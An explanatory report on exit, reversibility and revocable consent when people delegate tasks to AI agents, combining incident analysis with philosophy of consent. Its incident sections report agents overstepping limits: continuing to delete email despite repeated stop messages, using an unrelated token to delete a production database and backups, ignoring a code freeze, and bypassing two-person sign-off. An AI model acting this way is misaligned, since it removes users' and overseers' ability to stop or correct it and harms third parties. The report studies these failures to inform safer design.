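# Exit, reversibility and revocable consent in delegating tasks to AI agents

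## What it means to delegate a task to an AI agent and to withdraw from it

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to carry out a task in several steps. It does this by calling tools, which are programs that act on files, accounts or other systems. People use agents to write software, answer mail, shop and book travel. The user is the person who delegates the task and for whom the agent acts. Exit is the user's ability to end that delegation by halting the task, withdrawing the agent's access, undoing what it did or leaving the service. Whether consent to a delegation is valid without some form of exit is a question of ethics and law as well as software design.

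With most software, a person consents to an action and the consent ends once the action is done, so the question of withdrawing it rarely comes up. Agents are different, according to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), because one request can set off a cascade of smaller actions across several services and other agents while the person is away.

Definitions of an agent vary. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines one as a system that perceives its environment, reasons with some autonomy and acts toward goals that a user specified. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as an assignment of authority and responsibility, which brings accountability for the outcome. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) also calls an AI a "user" when it issues the request. Below, the user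 is always the person, and an agent that receives part of the task from another agent is a sub-agent.

### From instruction to result

A language model on its own only produces text. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the program that has to surround it, which builders call the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the harness works in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The harness puts the user's instruction into a longer text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a request to run a particular tool with particular inputs. For a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop can include hundreds of tool calls, and it ends when the model returns a message for the user and control goes back to the person.

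An AI agent works out its plan as it goes, so the user has no full list of actions to consent to when delegating a task. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, gives the example of the instruction "fix the failing tests", which might lead the agent to run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. The user chose none of these steps, and nobody could have listed the edits in advance because they depend on which errors the tests produce.

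The model never touches a file or an account. Its reply is, in Joshi's phrase, "a request, not a decision". Before the tool runs, the harness can reject the request, wait for a person or stop. Most exit mechanisms operate at this stage. Once the tool is running, how much the harness can control it depends on the tool's design.

Sub-agents can make it harder for a person to monitor and stop a delegated task. In Claude Code, a sub-agent works with its own record of the conversation, and the main agent gets back only a summary. Tomašev and colleagues consider longer chains, in which agent A delegates to B and B passes part of the work to C. A may have no way to monitor C and must rely on B's reports. The person who delegated the task to A is one step further removed, and if their instruction to stop reaches only A, C keeps running.

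### Effects, and the point after which nothing can prevent them

An effect is a change the agent makes outside itself, such as a deleted file, a payment or a sent message. Reading a web page normally produces none. Each effect has a commit point, the moment after which the system that produces the effect can no longer prevent it. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a study of the pause and cancel functions in agent software, gives as examples the handing off of an email for delivery and the request that captures a payment. Drafting the email and waiting for a person's approval both come before the commit point.

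To halt a task is to stop it so that no further effects occur. Joshi's core rule for a stop is that afterwards no new tool starts and no new request goes to the model. Under that rule, a payment tool that was already running when the user pressed Stop could still take the money two seconds later. Khan's stricter condition is that no further effect occurs once the person has seen that the run has stopped. This report uses "halt" in Khan's sense from here on.

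Authority is the set of permissions and credentials that let the agent act for the user, such as a login, a stored card, or the right to write to a folder. A user can hand it over in limited amounts. The kinds of delegation defined in *Overlaying Governance* (2026) include authority that holds only under stated conditions, authority that expires, and authority that agents may pass on only a fixed number of times. An agent can keep its authority after the user has withdrawn consent. If a user changes their mind but leaves the card on file, the agent can still pay with it, though it no longer has the user's consent. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026), an analysis of eight production agents, traces how this also happens without any change of mind, when permission that a user gave for good reasons stays usable after those reasons have gone.

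What remains after the commit point is repair. Restoration returns the affected state exactly to what it was. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for it:

- Someone recorded the earlier state in full.
- The party who wants to undo the action can already write that state back without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

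A backup meets only the first of these. Restoring an old copy of a file can also erase what a colleague has written in it since, so even a technically perfect restoration may do new damage.

Compensation is a second action that makes up for an effect without erasing it, such as a refund or a correction. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a booked ticket that the traveler cancels for a fee. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effect or acceptably compensate for it. The paper classes an action as irreversible when compensation is either unavailable or prohibitively costly, so the same cancellation fee may be a nuisance for one user but make the booking irreversible for another.

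Whether an action can be undone depends on its consequences, and the command that produced them can mislead. For example, reverting a file on one's own computer does not retract a release that other people have already downloaded. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) uses nearly this example to argue that designers should describe undo in terms of what happened to the world.

### Revocable consent and reversible action

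Consent is revocable if the user can withdraw it before the next step, ending the agent's permission to act under it. An action is reversible if someone can undo its effect afterward. Consent can be revocable even if the actions taken under it are irreversible, and vice versa.

Suppose an agent is sending fifty invitations one at a time, and the user stops it after the tenth. Because consent was revocable, the other forty invitations are never sent, but the first ten stay sent. Now suppose an agent renames a thousand photographs overnight with no stop control, but keeps a list of the old names. The user cannot withdraw during the night but can restore the old names in the morning.

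The field's vocabulary makes it easy to confuse taking a task back with undoing what the agent has done. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI, requires delegation to be "reversible", meaning that a person can take the work back. That is a sensible requirement, but it concerns who does the next piece of work and does not ensure that completed work can be undone. It is also wrong to treat permission as evidence of safety. Waghmare and Sufi point out that permission to call a tool does not establish whether anyone can undo a mistake made with it.

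Zhai and colleagues divide an agent's state into its context, the information it has accumulated, and the state of the outside world. Cutting off the end of the record always rolls back the context, but the outside world can be only partly rolled back. A user who clicks "rewind" and sees the last ten minutes vanish from the conversation may reasonably assume that the actions taken in that time were undone too, even when they were not. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), which draws on public incidents with coding agents, recommends that recovery screens separate restoring the conversation from restoring the files or any outside system.

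Revocability also depends on how finely the work is divided. If an agent cancels, pays and writes to the host in a single tool call, the user cannot withdraw between those actions.

### A trip moved by a week

A user tells an agent to move their trip back by a week. The agent searches for flights, holds a seat on one, cancels the old non-refundable ticket, pays for the new one and emails the host the new dates.

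Much of this is within reach of current systems, though not everyone permits it. FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026) reports that on November 12, 2026, Travelport, Mastercard and two other companies announced a live transaction in which an AI agent searched for a flight, booked it, paid and had the ticket issued. The transaction was a demonstration, with no date for a commercial service, and did not include a cancellation. United Airlines bars AI agents from booking flights for travelers, citing security risks and possible breaches of federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*.

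| Step | Commit point | What the user can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Search for flights | None | Nothing to undo |
| Hold a seat | The airline records the hold | Restore: release the hold or let it lapse |
| Cancel the old ticket | The airline accepts the cancellation | Neither: the fare is lost and the airline need not reinstate the booking |
| Pay for the new ticket | The payment request captures the money | Compensate: cancel for whatever refund the fare and the rules allow |
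| Email the host | The mail system hands the message off for delivery | Compensate: send a correction |

The old ticket does not meet the requirement that the user can restore the earlier state, because only the airline can change its records. The user might buy a seat on the old flight again at that day's price, which for some travelers would count as compensation. In this example the seat costs more than the user would accept, so the step is irreversible.

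How much of the payment the user can recover depends on details that few travelers would think to mention in an instruction. For tickets bought at least seven days before departure, the US Department of Transportation's *Buying a Ticket* requires airlines to offer either a free 24-hour hold at the quoted price or a full refund for cancellation within 24 hours. An airline that offers the hold can refuse the refund, in which case the user may be unable to cancel for free once the AI agent has paid. The rule does not cover tickets bought from online travel agencies or other third-party agents. The AI agent's choice of where to buy, perhaps a dozen tool calls into the task, can therefore determine whether the user has a right to a refund.

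The email is the step on which researchers disagree. Tomašev and colleagues list sending an external email among irreversible tasks, Zhai and colleagues call it compensable, and Waghmare and Sufi put deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in their most severe class even if the sender can delete the stored message. Much of the disagreement goes away if one considers what the message did. A second email can correct a wrong date, provided the host has not already given the room to someone else. If the agent had included the user's medical reason for the change, a second email could not undo the disclosure.

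The order of the steps matters too. If the user halts the task right after the cancellation, even a halt that works perfectly leaves them with no ticket and a hold that is running out, which is worse than either finishing or never starting. Zhai and colleagues suggest arranging work so that irreversible steps come late. If the agent pays for the new flight before it cancels the old one, a halt between the two steps leaves the user with two tickets, one of them possibly refundable.

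### The moments at which a user can exit

Before an action, exit is possible at an approval gate, where the agent must wait for a person's decision. In the Travelport demonstration, the traveler approved a specific booking and price, and the payment would not have gone through if the transaction had differed from them. Much of today's software makes such gates optional. Claude Code has a mode that asks before every file edit and shell command, but in recent versions most interactive sessions start in a different mode. In that mode, a classifier checks most actions for risk and blocks the risky ones without asking the user.

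A user can withdraw during a task by halting the agent. In Claude Code, pressing Escape cancels the running tool call, and the agent waits for a new instruction. When an agent is booking a trip, a halt is most valuable while the agent is still searching or holding a seat.

Once an agent's action has taken effect, exit means reversing the effect or compensating for it. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can rewind the edits. According to Anthropic's guide, such checkpoints cannot cover actions on remote systems such as databases. In the trip example, every effect is on somebody else's system, so checkpoints would not help the traveler, who depends on the airline's rules and the host's goodwill.

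The user can also end the arrangement itself, by withdrawing the agent's authority or leaving the service. *Delegation Rights* (2026) sets a demanding standard for this: the agent's credentials stop working, pending actions stop, any applicable duties to delete data take effect, and the user keeps the underlying account. Once the trip is settled, the agent may still hold the card and the mailbox login. Withdrawing them doesn't affect the flight, but it prevents further purchases if the withdrawal reaches every sub-agent. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* warns that it may not reach them all.

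A capable model does not guarantee any of these moments. Wang and colleagues studied 695 documented incidents and found that whether people can notice, stop or reverse a failure depends largely on how someone sets the agent up for use, and not only on the model. Feng and colleagues likewise treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. Builders choose which exits exist, so it makes sense to ask which ones users must have for their consent to count.

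On a lenient view, agreement at the start is enough if the user understood what could happen. A stricter view requires that the user can withdraw before each further step. The strictest requires that the user can undo whatever the agent has done, which would rule out delegating even the email to the host if it disclosed anything private, since a disclosure can't be undone. The standard may also have to differ from step to step. For the old ticket, the option to withdraw is useful only before the agent cancels it. A user who had no chance to withdraw then consented to losing the fare, if at all, only when they made the one-sentence request that began the task.

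## What happened when people tried to stop or undo an agent

Public records of AI failures describe many cases in which people wanted to stop an agent or undo its work and couldn't. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published an analysis of 695 incidents in which a deployed system failed the people who used or encountered it. Their categories are useful for understanding what can go wrong, but individual cases show more clearly what a user could do at the time.

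### The 695 incidents

The incidents come from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, two public collections of summarized press reports that together held 3,754 records in June 2026. The researchers searched for the names of 98 agent products, for the tag "agentic", and for "agent" or "bot" in the titles. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They read the underlying reports and dropped 255 candidates because the system was not an agent, no failure or harm had occurred, or the failure did not arise between the agent and the people around it.

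The researchers checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or one for every three it found. All 23 fitted the existing categories, which is some evidence that the list of failure types is fairly complete.

The researchers coded 453 incidents as low autonomy, where a person takes part in each contribution the system makes, and 242 as high autonomy, where the agent takes the lead and the person only delegates, approves or observes. They developed the failure categories from the incidents, starting with a random 200 and revising the categories through more than sixteen rounds. To check the coding, two of them independently coded a fifth of the incidents. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.95 for autonomy and between 0.74 and 0.93 for the failure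 categories.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Incidents | At high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | People don't know that it is an AI, or in what role it acts | 88 | 25 (28%) |
| Unclear provenance | People can't tell where information came from | 224 | 40 (18%) |
| Limited visibility | Users can't see what the agent is doing or has done | 38 | 19 (50%) |
| **Insufficient control** | Users can't easily pause, redirect or constrain it | 81 | 36 (44%) |
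| Boundary violation | The agent does more than the user delegated | 261 | 91 (35%) |
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it spreads | 152 | 38 (25%) |
| **No timely intervention** | People see the failure too late to prevent its effect | 60 | 54 (90%) |
| **Failed intervention or handoff** | Someone tries to stop the agent or take over, without success | 42 | 17 (40%) |
| **No effective repair** | People can't undo, correct or get a remedy for the harm | 42 | 20 (48%) |
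| Behavioral drift | Behavior moves away from what the user wants | 56 | 13 (23%) |
| Overextended authority | Permission for one purpose carries over into others | 44 | 28 (64%) |
| Unhealthy dependency | People come to rely on the agent too much | 54 | 5 (9%) |

One incident can count under several modes. The four in bold concern exit most directly. High-autonomy cases make up 35% of all incidents but 90% of those with no timely intervention. This is roughly what one would expect, because an agent that works through many steps alone can finish a harmful step before anyone checks.

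These numbers aren't failure rates, because nobody knows how many tasks people delegated over the same period. The repositories also lean toward severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language news. The screening kept only incidents that involved actual failure or harm, so a stop that worked in time would normally be missing from the data. The 42 failed interventions therefore can't be compared with the number of successful ones.

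The study also uses the term "agent" broadly. Its low-autonomy cases of failed intervention include the companion chatbot Replika, which continued its sexual advances after users rejected them. That failure is serious, but the users weren't trying to end a delegated task. The 17 high-autonomy cases are more relevant to delegation, though even that category is loose, since it covers both users who approve a plan beforehand and users who see only a summary afterwards.

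### Four messages to stop

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers and direct by chat message. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was running it on a Mac mini. After it had handled a small test inbox well for weeks, she gave it her real inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until she said so.

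The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software condenses the record of a long session to fit the model's input. According to Yue, whose account Willison (2026) quotes alongside her screenshot, during this process the agent lost her instruction to wait.

Yue could see the agent's commands because it posted them to the chat. One was to trash everything older than February 15 that was not on its list of messages to keep. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there.

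Yue's consent was conditional from the start, and by 6:01 she had clearly withdrawn whatever remained of it, so the agent had no permission for anything it deleted after that. But she could stop it only from a machine she had to run to.

She called the episode a "rookie mistake" and blamed overconfidence after the weeks of success, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. But she had been more careful than most users would be. Before the incident, she had gone through the agent's instruction files and deleted every line she could find that told it to be proactive.

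How much she lost is unclear. Wang and colleagues say she lost more than 200 emails and call the deletion irreversible. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), which rests on a single news report, describes only an attempt to delete. The command in the screenshot moved messages to the trash, where a user can normally still find them. Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email* says administrators of organizational accounts can restore most mail for 25 days even after it is permanently deleted. "Irreversible" is probably too strong, at least for the first few weeks.

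OpenClaw made a small repair to the product. Its notes for test version 2026.2.24 list "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" among new phrases that abort a run (OpenClaw, 2026). Yue had typed both. Before this version, the software had apparently passed them to the model as part of the conversation.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy kept apart from the live system. The company's founder, Crane, describes what happened in a post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

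The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It needed an access token to do this and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had stored the token there for managing web domains, but it also worked for deletions. In nine seconds, a single request removed the live database and the backups attached to the same volume. Railway's system did not ask anyone to confirm the deletion.

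By the time Crane found out, there was nothing left to stop. He contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than thirty hours later the company still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. He restored the newest backup he could reach himself, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, his customers had no record of the renters who were arriving to collect cars. He spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and email confirmations.

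By April 30, both Crane and Railway had confirmed that the data was recovered (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Railway explained that it keeps separate offsite copies for disasters and that the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The recovery still falls short of Waghmare and Sufi's standard for restoration, because the user could not do it without another party's help. Crane did not know for more than a day whether that help would come.

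Abdelwahab also discloses that anyone who deleted the same volume in Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The programming interface, which scripts and agents use, deleted it immediately. Another customer had run into the same problem eleven days earlier. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told that customer that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window covered only deletions made in the dashboard.

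Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views. It is hard to know whether the publicity made Railway look harder for his data, but other users can't count on publicity to recover theirs. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) describes a more lasting remedy, which extends the 48-hour window to deletions made through the programming interface.

Crane complains that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make that option obvious. Both have reputations to protect. On either account, PocketOS had put a token in the agent's environment that could do far more than anyone at the company realized.

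Much of the press coverage focused on the agent's "confession", a list of the safety rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because the model wrote it afterwards in answer to an angry question.

### Rules that did not hold

Crane's project had written instructions against destructive commands. A founder using Replit's coding agent in July 2025 had in effect given the same instruction by declaring a freeze on all code and actions. The agent ran destructive commands on the live system anyway and deleted the production database. The founder learned of this only after the deletion was complete, so the only control available was the freeze, which was an instruction to the model.

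Wang and colleagues describe a prohibition of this kind as "a request the agent weighs against others". Revoking the agent's write access to the database would have been a freeze in the stronger sense, because the commands would have failed whatever the model produced.

Enforced rules can fail too, if the agent has the authority to bypass them. In December 2025 an engineer at Amazon Web Services assigned the company's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a bug. Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it skip the two-person sign-off normally required for changes to live systems. It deleted and recreated the environment, and a service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. The people who lost the service had never dealt with the agent and had no way to control it. This was at least the second such disruption within months, and Amazon tightened its review requirements only afterwards.

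### What was left to restore

In 2025, a user asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear one project's cache. The agent ran a command that deleted an entire drive partition. The command bypasses the recycle bin, so attempts to recover the files largely failed.

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber pages, and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of constitutional law lecture notes. Baude had no more chance to stop the deletion than the Antigravity user did, but he was luckier because he happened to keep his files in Dropbox. He got them back through the service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that he could recover them because Dropbox's version history kept older copies where Claude could not delete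 them.

Working on a copy protects the original files only if the two are really separate. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* relays a developer's account of Claude Code deleting 48,218 files in 103 seconds in September 2026. Cross adds that the developer had told the agent to change only a test copy. The cause was a directory junction, a Windows feature that makes one folder lead to another, which apparently connected the copy to the real project. The evidence is thin, since the developer has deleted the original Reddit post. If the account is accurate, the user took a sensible precaution that failed for a reason few people would have checked.

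Backups cannot undo every effect of an agent's actions. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed another member from a waitlist while exploring a gym's booking system. The user asked the agent to reverse this, and it replied that it had no way to do so. The member who was removed had delegated nothing to the agent and was a stranger to its user.

### Deployment or model?

Early in the paper, Wang and colleagues write that exit depends on the deployment and "not only" on the model. By the end, they write that it depends on the deployment "rather than" the model. The cases support the first claim well but the second only in part.

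PocketOS is the closest of these cases to an experiment. Deletion of the same volume was reversible for 48 hours through one interface and immediate through the other, and the model did not cause that difference. Similarly, in the OpenClaw case, a longer list of stop phrases meant that more user messages could stop the agent, without any change to the model. Baude's recovery did not depend on Claude.

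The model still matters, partly because it affects how often people need to stop an agent or undo its work. The study includes only failures, so its data cannot show how many a better model would have avoided. Crane stresses that he was using the most capable model on the market, with explicit safety rules. His case is good evidence that a strong model was not enough to prevent failure in April 2026, but one case can't show that the choice of model makes no difference.

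A model's choices can also destroy the means of recovery. The Antigravity agent used a command that bypassed the recycle bin, when another command might have left the files there. The PocketOS agent searched for a token when it could have stopped and asked. A stricter deployment would have blocked both actions, but a more cautious model with the same permissions might not have attempted them.

The researchers propose, but have not run, a test that would help. It would keep the model and the task fixed, vary the deployment, and record whether the user could have seen, stopped and undone each failure. Supporting the stronger claim would also require swapping models within a fixed deployment.

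Unlike the model, the deployment can be checked before a user decides whether to delegate. Someone can find out, for example, whether a deletion takes effect immediately and which credentials the agent can reach. But the person who knows these things often isn't the user. Crane writes that he would never have stored the token had he known that it could delete live data.

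## Why consent can be withdrawn, and when it may bind

Almost everyone would agree that Summer Yue's agent should have stopped when she told it to. It is harder to explain why, because she was calm when she set the task and alarmed when she objected, and people can't get out of a promise just by changing their minds.

### What consent does, and how a promise differs

Consent makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong someone. A hairdresser may cut a customer's hair but not a stranger's. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, calls consent morally valid when it creates such a permission. Coercion or serious ignorance can make consent invalid even if the person said yes.

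Dougherty (2013) explains in *Fickle consent* that someone who promises gives another person a right and takes on a duty, while someone who consents gives up a right of their own and releases the other person from a duty. The promiser can't cancel the duty alone, but the person who consented can normally take the right back by saying so.

*Promises and Consent* (Heir, 2025) uses an example to distinguish breaking a promise from withdrawing consent. A guest promises to stay for dinner until ten and gets up to leave at nine. She is breaking her promise, but the host may not lock the door. Similarly, a user who signs up to an agent service for a year may owe the whole year's fee after quitting in March, but that debt does not entitle the provider to keep sending mail from the user's account.

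The philosopher Hallie Liberto thinks nobody should accept certain promises. As Heir describes her view before disputing it, a promise gives its recipient some control over the other person's later choice, and outsiders ought not to control some choices, such as whether to have a child. Heir replies that a promise to do something that requires consent at the time normally binds only if the person consents when the time comes, so accepting it is harmless. Even after an unconditional promise, a person who backed out would have at most a duty to do something else instead. For example, someone who promised a kidney and backed out might owe the patient help after the transplant. Both philosophers agree that a promise never permits anyone to go ahead against the person's will.

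### Why the latest word counts

Dougherty starts from two invented cases. In the first, Alfred asks a friend to pierce his ear, then loses his nerve on the day and says no. The friend knows that Alfred always loses his nerve and later regains it. In the second, Bethany tells a neighbor he can cross her lawn, then takes it back because she wrongly believes he stole her garden gnome. The friend and the neighbor can both expect to be told later that going ahead would have been fine, but it would still be wrong for them to do it. People could have lived by a rule that made the first yes final, so we need an explanation of why they don't.

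Several explanations of why consent can be withdrawn fall short. Watching someone override your will may be awful, but that doesn't explain the wrong, because the neighbor would wrong Bethany even if she were out. An unspoken condition in the first yes, "unless I change my mind", doesn't explain it either, because Alfred's friend would have to stop even if Alfred had said outright that there were no conditions. Dougherty rejects the most obvious explanation, autonomy, because Alfred's earlier decision was just as much his own, so a friend who acts on it is still letting Alfred run his life. Giving each stage of a life its own separate claim to respect doesn't help, because then nobody's past self could bind them to a promise.

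Dougherty instead asks which general rule would serve people best, and proposes that, outside binding contracts, well-formed present dissent outweighs past consent. Dissent is well-formed if the person dissenting is in a suitable state of mind. The rule gives others a weighty reason to respect such dissent, but other reasons can sometimes defeat it. For example, someone running from a violent mob may cross Bethany's lawn even if she objects.

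Two interests support the rule that consent can be withdrawn, and the first is flexibility. People learn more over time, and their values tend to improve with experience, so they benefit from being able to revise a permission. In Dougherty's example, Antonio, while in love, told his boyfriend he could enter Antonio's home whenever he liked. Now that they are enemies, Antonio needs to be able to withdraw that permission. But this argument is weaker than it looks, because people could protect themselves by attaching conditions to their consent if it were irrevocable by default, and under the actual rule they can bind themselves with promises and penalties. Dougherty concedes that flexibility alone might not settle the matter.

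The second interest, avoiding error, explains more of why consent can be withdrawn. You can usually find out whether someone consents now by asking them. If what counts is whether they consented last week, you have to rely on memory and the exact words used, and the person loses some of their authority over what they meant. In Dougherty's example, Maria invites Daniel home for sex after several drinks and then changes her mind. If first consent were final, Daniel could argue, and might even believe, that she had consented unconditionally in the bar, but that argument is irrelevant if only her present consent counts.

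The same two interests explain the exception for contracts. A written lease records what the landlord agreed to, so there is little to misremember. The tenant also relies heavily on the agreement, while the landlord has relatively little to lose by being held to it. Dougherty thinks it is better for consent to bind in such cases, but not when people have much more to lose, as in contracts of indentured servitude.

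### The cliff and the operating table

Sun defends a stronger claim about a narrower subject. Her main case comes from a video that spread widely in 2013. A woman named Jessica stands on a cliff in a harness, about to swing into a canyon, and can't make herself jump. She says repeatedly that she does not want her boyfriend, Clayton, to push her, and he promises not to, but then he does. In a later interview, Jessica said that she had told him earlier that day to push her if she couldn't jump, and that she was glad he had pushed her. Sun argues that Clayton still wronged her by doing so.

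One of her arguments is that consent you can't take back requires you to know more because it is a bigger commitment, much as a shopper checks a sweater more carefully when all sales are final. Some of what you need to know is about yourself. Even if you try on a dress and learn everything about it, you can't sensibly agree to wear it unaltered at a gala in a year, because your body or your taste may change. Jessica could have studied canyon swinging for weeks without learning how afraid she would be on the edge.

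Sun holds that consent of this kind is valid until the person revokes it, so her consent need not have been worthless from the beginning. Similarly, if a user knowingly starts an agent that has no stop control, they can still have consented to what it does before they object, but not to what it does afterward. The case is different if the user wrongly believed there was a working stop button, because that mistake bears on whether to delegate at all.

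Sun also argues that the power to consent protects bodily integrity as well as autonomy, and that a person has no authority to take away their future self's means of protecting their body. This explains why a frightened or confused person's objections still count, even if that person isn't choosing autonomously. Those objections need not always prevail. A family may be right to commit a suicidal relative to a hospital against her will, but Sun takes the guilt they feel as a sign that they have also infringed something.

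Dougherty and Sun disagree about a patient who agrees to surgery without anesthetic and then, in pain and fear, begs the surgeon to stop. Dougherty finds it plausible that the surgeon may carry on, because the patient's disturbed state makes the dissent ill-formed. Sun argues that carrying on would be a violation, because pain and fear are legitimate reasons to withdraw consent, and calm people tend to underestimate them. She adds that nobody would excuse a man for ignoring his partner's refusal on the grounds that she was too frightened to think clearly.

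Sun's view seems stronger. If stopping halfway through an operation may kill the patient, as her opponent can point out, the danger justifies continuing and the earlier consent adds little. The matter is simpler for software. Yue's messages were agitated, and an agent that discounted agitated messages would have ignored her when she was right.

### Does anyone consent to a tool?

One could object that an AI agent is just a tool, like a lawnmower, and that people don't consent to tools. Giving an agent more standing than a tool also has risks. Mukherjee and Chang (2025) report in *Agentic AI* the worry that if AI systems counted as legal persons, those who deploy them could use that status to evade responsibility.

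The objection is right that a user's consent isn't a transaction with the software, but there are usually people behind the software, and the user gives consent to them. For example, a company that runs an agent on its own servers would wrong a customer if it used the agent to log in to the customer's mailbox and send messages without permission.

The objection has more force when people run open-source agents on their own machines, as Yue did. Nobody else was acting on her mail, so saying that the agent deleted it "without consent" partly means that her own equipment was out of her control. She still needed a way to stop it, but that need doesn't depend on consent, just as a chainsaw needs an off switch whether or not consent is involved. She might also have a complaint against the developers if they led users to expect that typing "stop" would work.

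Users should also be able to withdraw consent because they may be held responsible for what an agent does. Mukherjee and Chang use Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which a person is blamed for something over which they had little real control. A user is in that position if they tell an agent to stop, it continues, and they must answer to an airline or an employer for what it did next.

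### Money, accounts and a name

Sun limits her argument to the body. She accepts that consent about property can be irrevocable, as with gifts: if you give someone a book and later change your mind, they don't become a thief. Most of what agents act on is property, so her conclusion doesn't apply directly.

A gift is a poor model for delegation, however, because the recipient may use it for their own purposes. An agent is supposed to use the user's money for the user's purposes, and the user is the authority on what those are. Delegation is closer to Bethany's permission to cross the lawn, which she could still take back even though it concerned property.

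Dougherty's case for revocability does not depend on the body. The argument from flexibility applies fully to agents, since users learn what a task involves largely by watching it happen. The argument from error applies less well. Software can keep an exact record of what the user said, so misremembering is less of a danger than it was with Maria and Daniel. But the record may be lost, as Yue discovered when her instruction to wait disappeared, and an exact record of "clean up my files" doesn't settle which files the user meant. Agents also work while people are away, so they can't easily ask. When a user does send a message to stop, though, it is the best evidence of what they want.

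Most of the reasons for making contracts binding don't apply between a user and an agent. A tenant who has moved in needs the landlord's consent to last, but an agent has no plans that a user's change of mind would upset, and its provider loses at most a fee. Airlines and hotels do rely on what the agent has agreed to, and they may hold the user to a completed booking. Their reliance is a reason to honor that booking, but it doesn't oblige the user to let the agent make more.

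A person's name and accounts are harder to classify as either body or external property. Schaefer and Wertheimer (2010), in *The Right to Withdraw from Research*, observe that society protects the body more strictly than external resources. A mailbox isn't part of the body, but friends and employers read messages sent from it as the person's own words, and a refund can't repair a friendship those messages damage. Dougherty gives special weight to intimate property, such as Antonio's home. An agent's writing in someone's name probably deserves similar weight, which strengthens the case for letting the user withdraw at any moment.

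### Withdrawing from medical research

The debate about stopping partway is most developed in medical research. The Nuremberg Code, written after the trials of Nazi doctors, initially gave subjects a narrow right to withdraw. They could end an experiment only if they reached a state in which continuing seemed impossible. *The evolution of withdrawal* traces how this became a right that requires no reason. US federal rules now let participants leave at any time without penalty or loss of benefits to which they are otherwise entitled.

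Some ethicists think the right to withdraw from research should have limits. *Research Participation and the Right to Withdraw* (2005) argues that competent people who have consented should not necessarily have an unconditional right to leave. Chwang, in *Against the Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research*, imagines a trial of a safe but very expensive drug. Subjects take it and wear a clip on one finger for five minutes. The researcher needs every reading, so the study won't happen without a guarantee that everyone will stay. Chwang sees nothing wrong with subjects waiving their right to withdraw in this case, and he thinks that forbidding the waiver also limits their autonomy.

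He answers the objection that the waiver is irreversible by pointing out that people may agree to amputations and blood transfusions, which are irreversible too. He argues that irreversibility calls for a higher standard of proof that the person really wants this.

Schaefer and Wertheimer point out that researchers can't physically force anyone to stay in any case. The live question is whether subjects may agree to pay a penalty for leaving. They doubt that a general principle of "continual consent" can rule this out, because it would also rule out ordinary contracts, such as one in which a furniture maker owes a penalty if 500 hotel beds arrive late. They rest the right to leave without penalty on five more modest reasons, most of which also fit AI agents:

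| Reason in research | Does it apply to a user and an AI agent? |
|---|---|
| Researchers know far more about the risks than subjects do | Yes: the provider sees failures across many users, and each user sees only their own |
| Subjects can't predict how burdensome taking part will be | Yes: the agent chooses its steps as it goes |
| Researchers can recruit spare subjects, but a subject can't spread the risk | Yes: a provider serves many customers, and most people have one main inbox |
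| Research intrudes on the body | Rarely, unless the agent controls a robot or medical device |
| The right to leave supports public trust in research | Probably, though providers also have commercial reasons to seem trustworthy |

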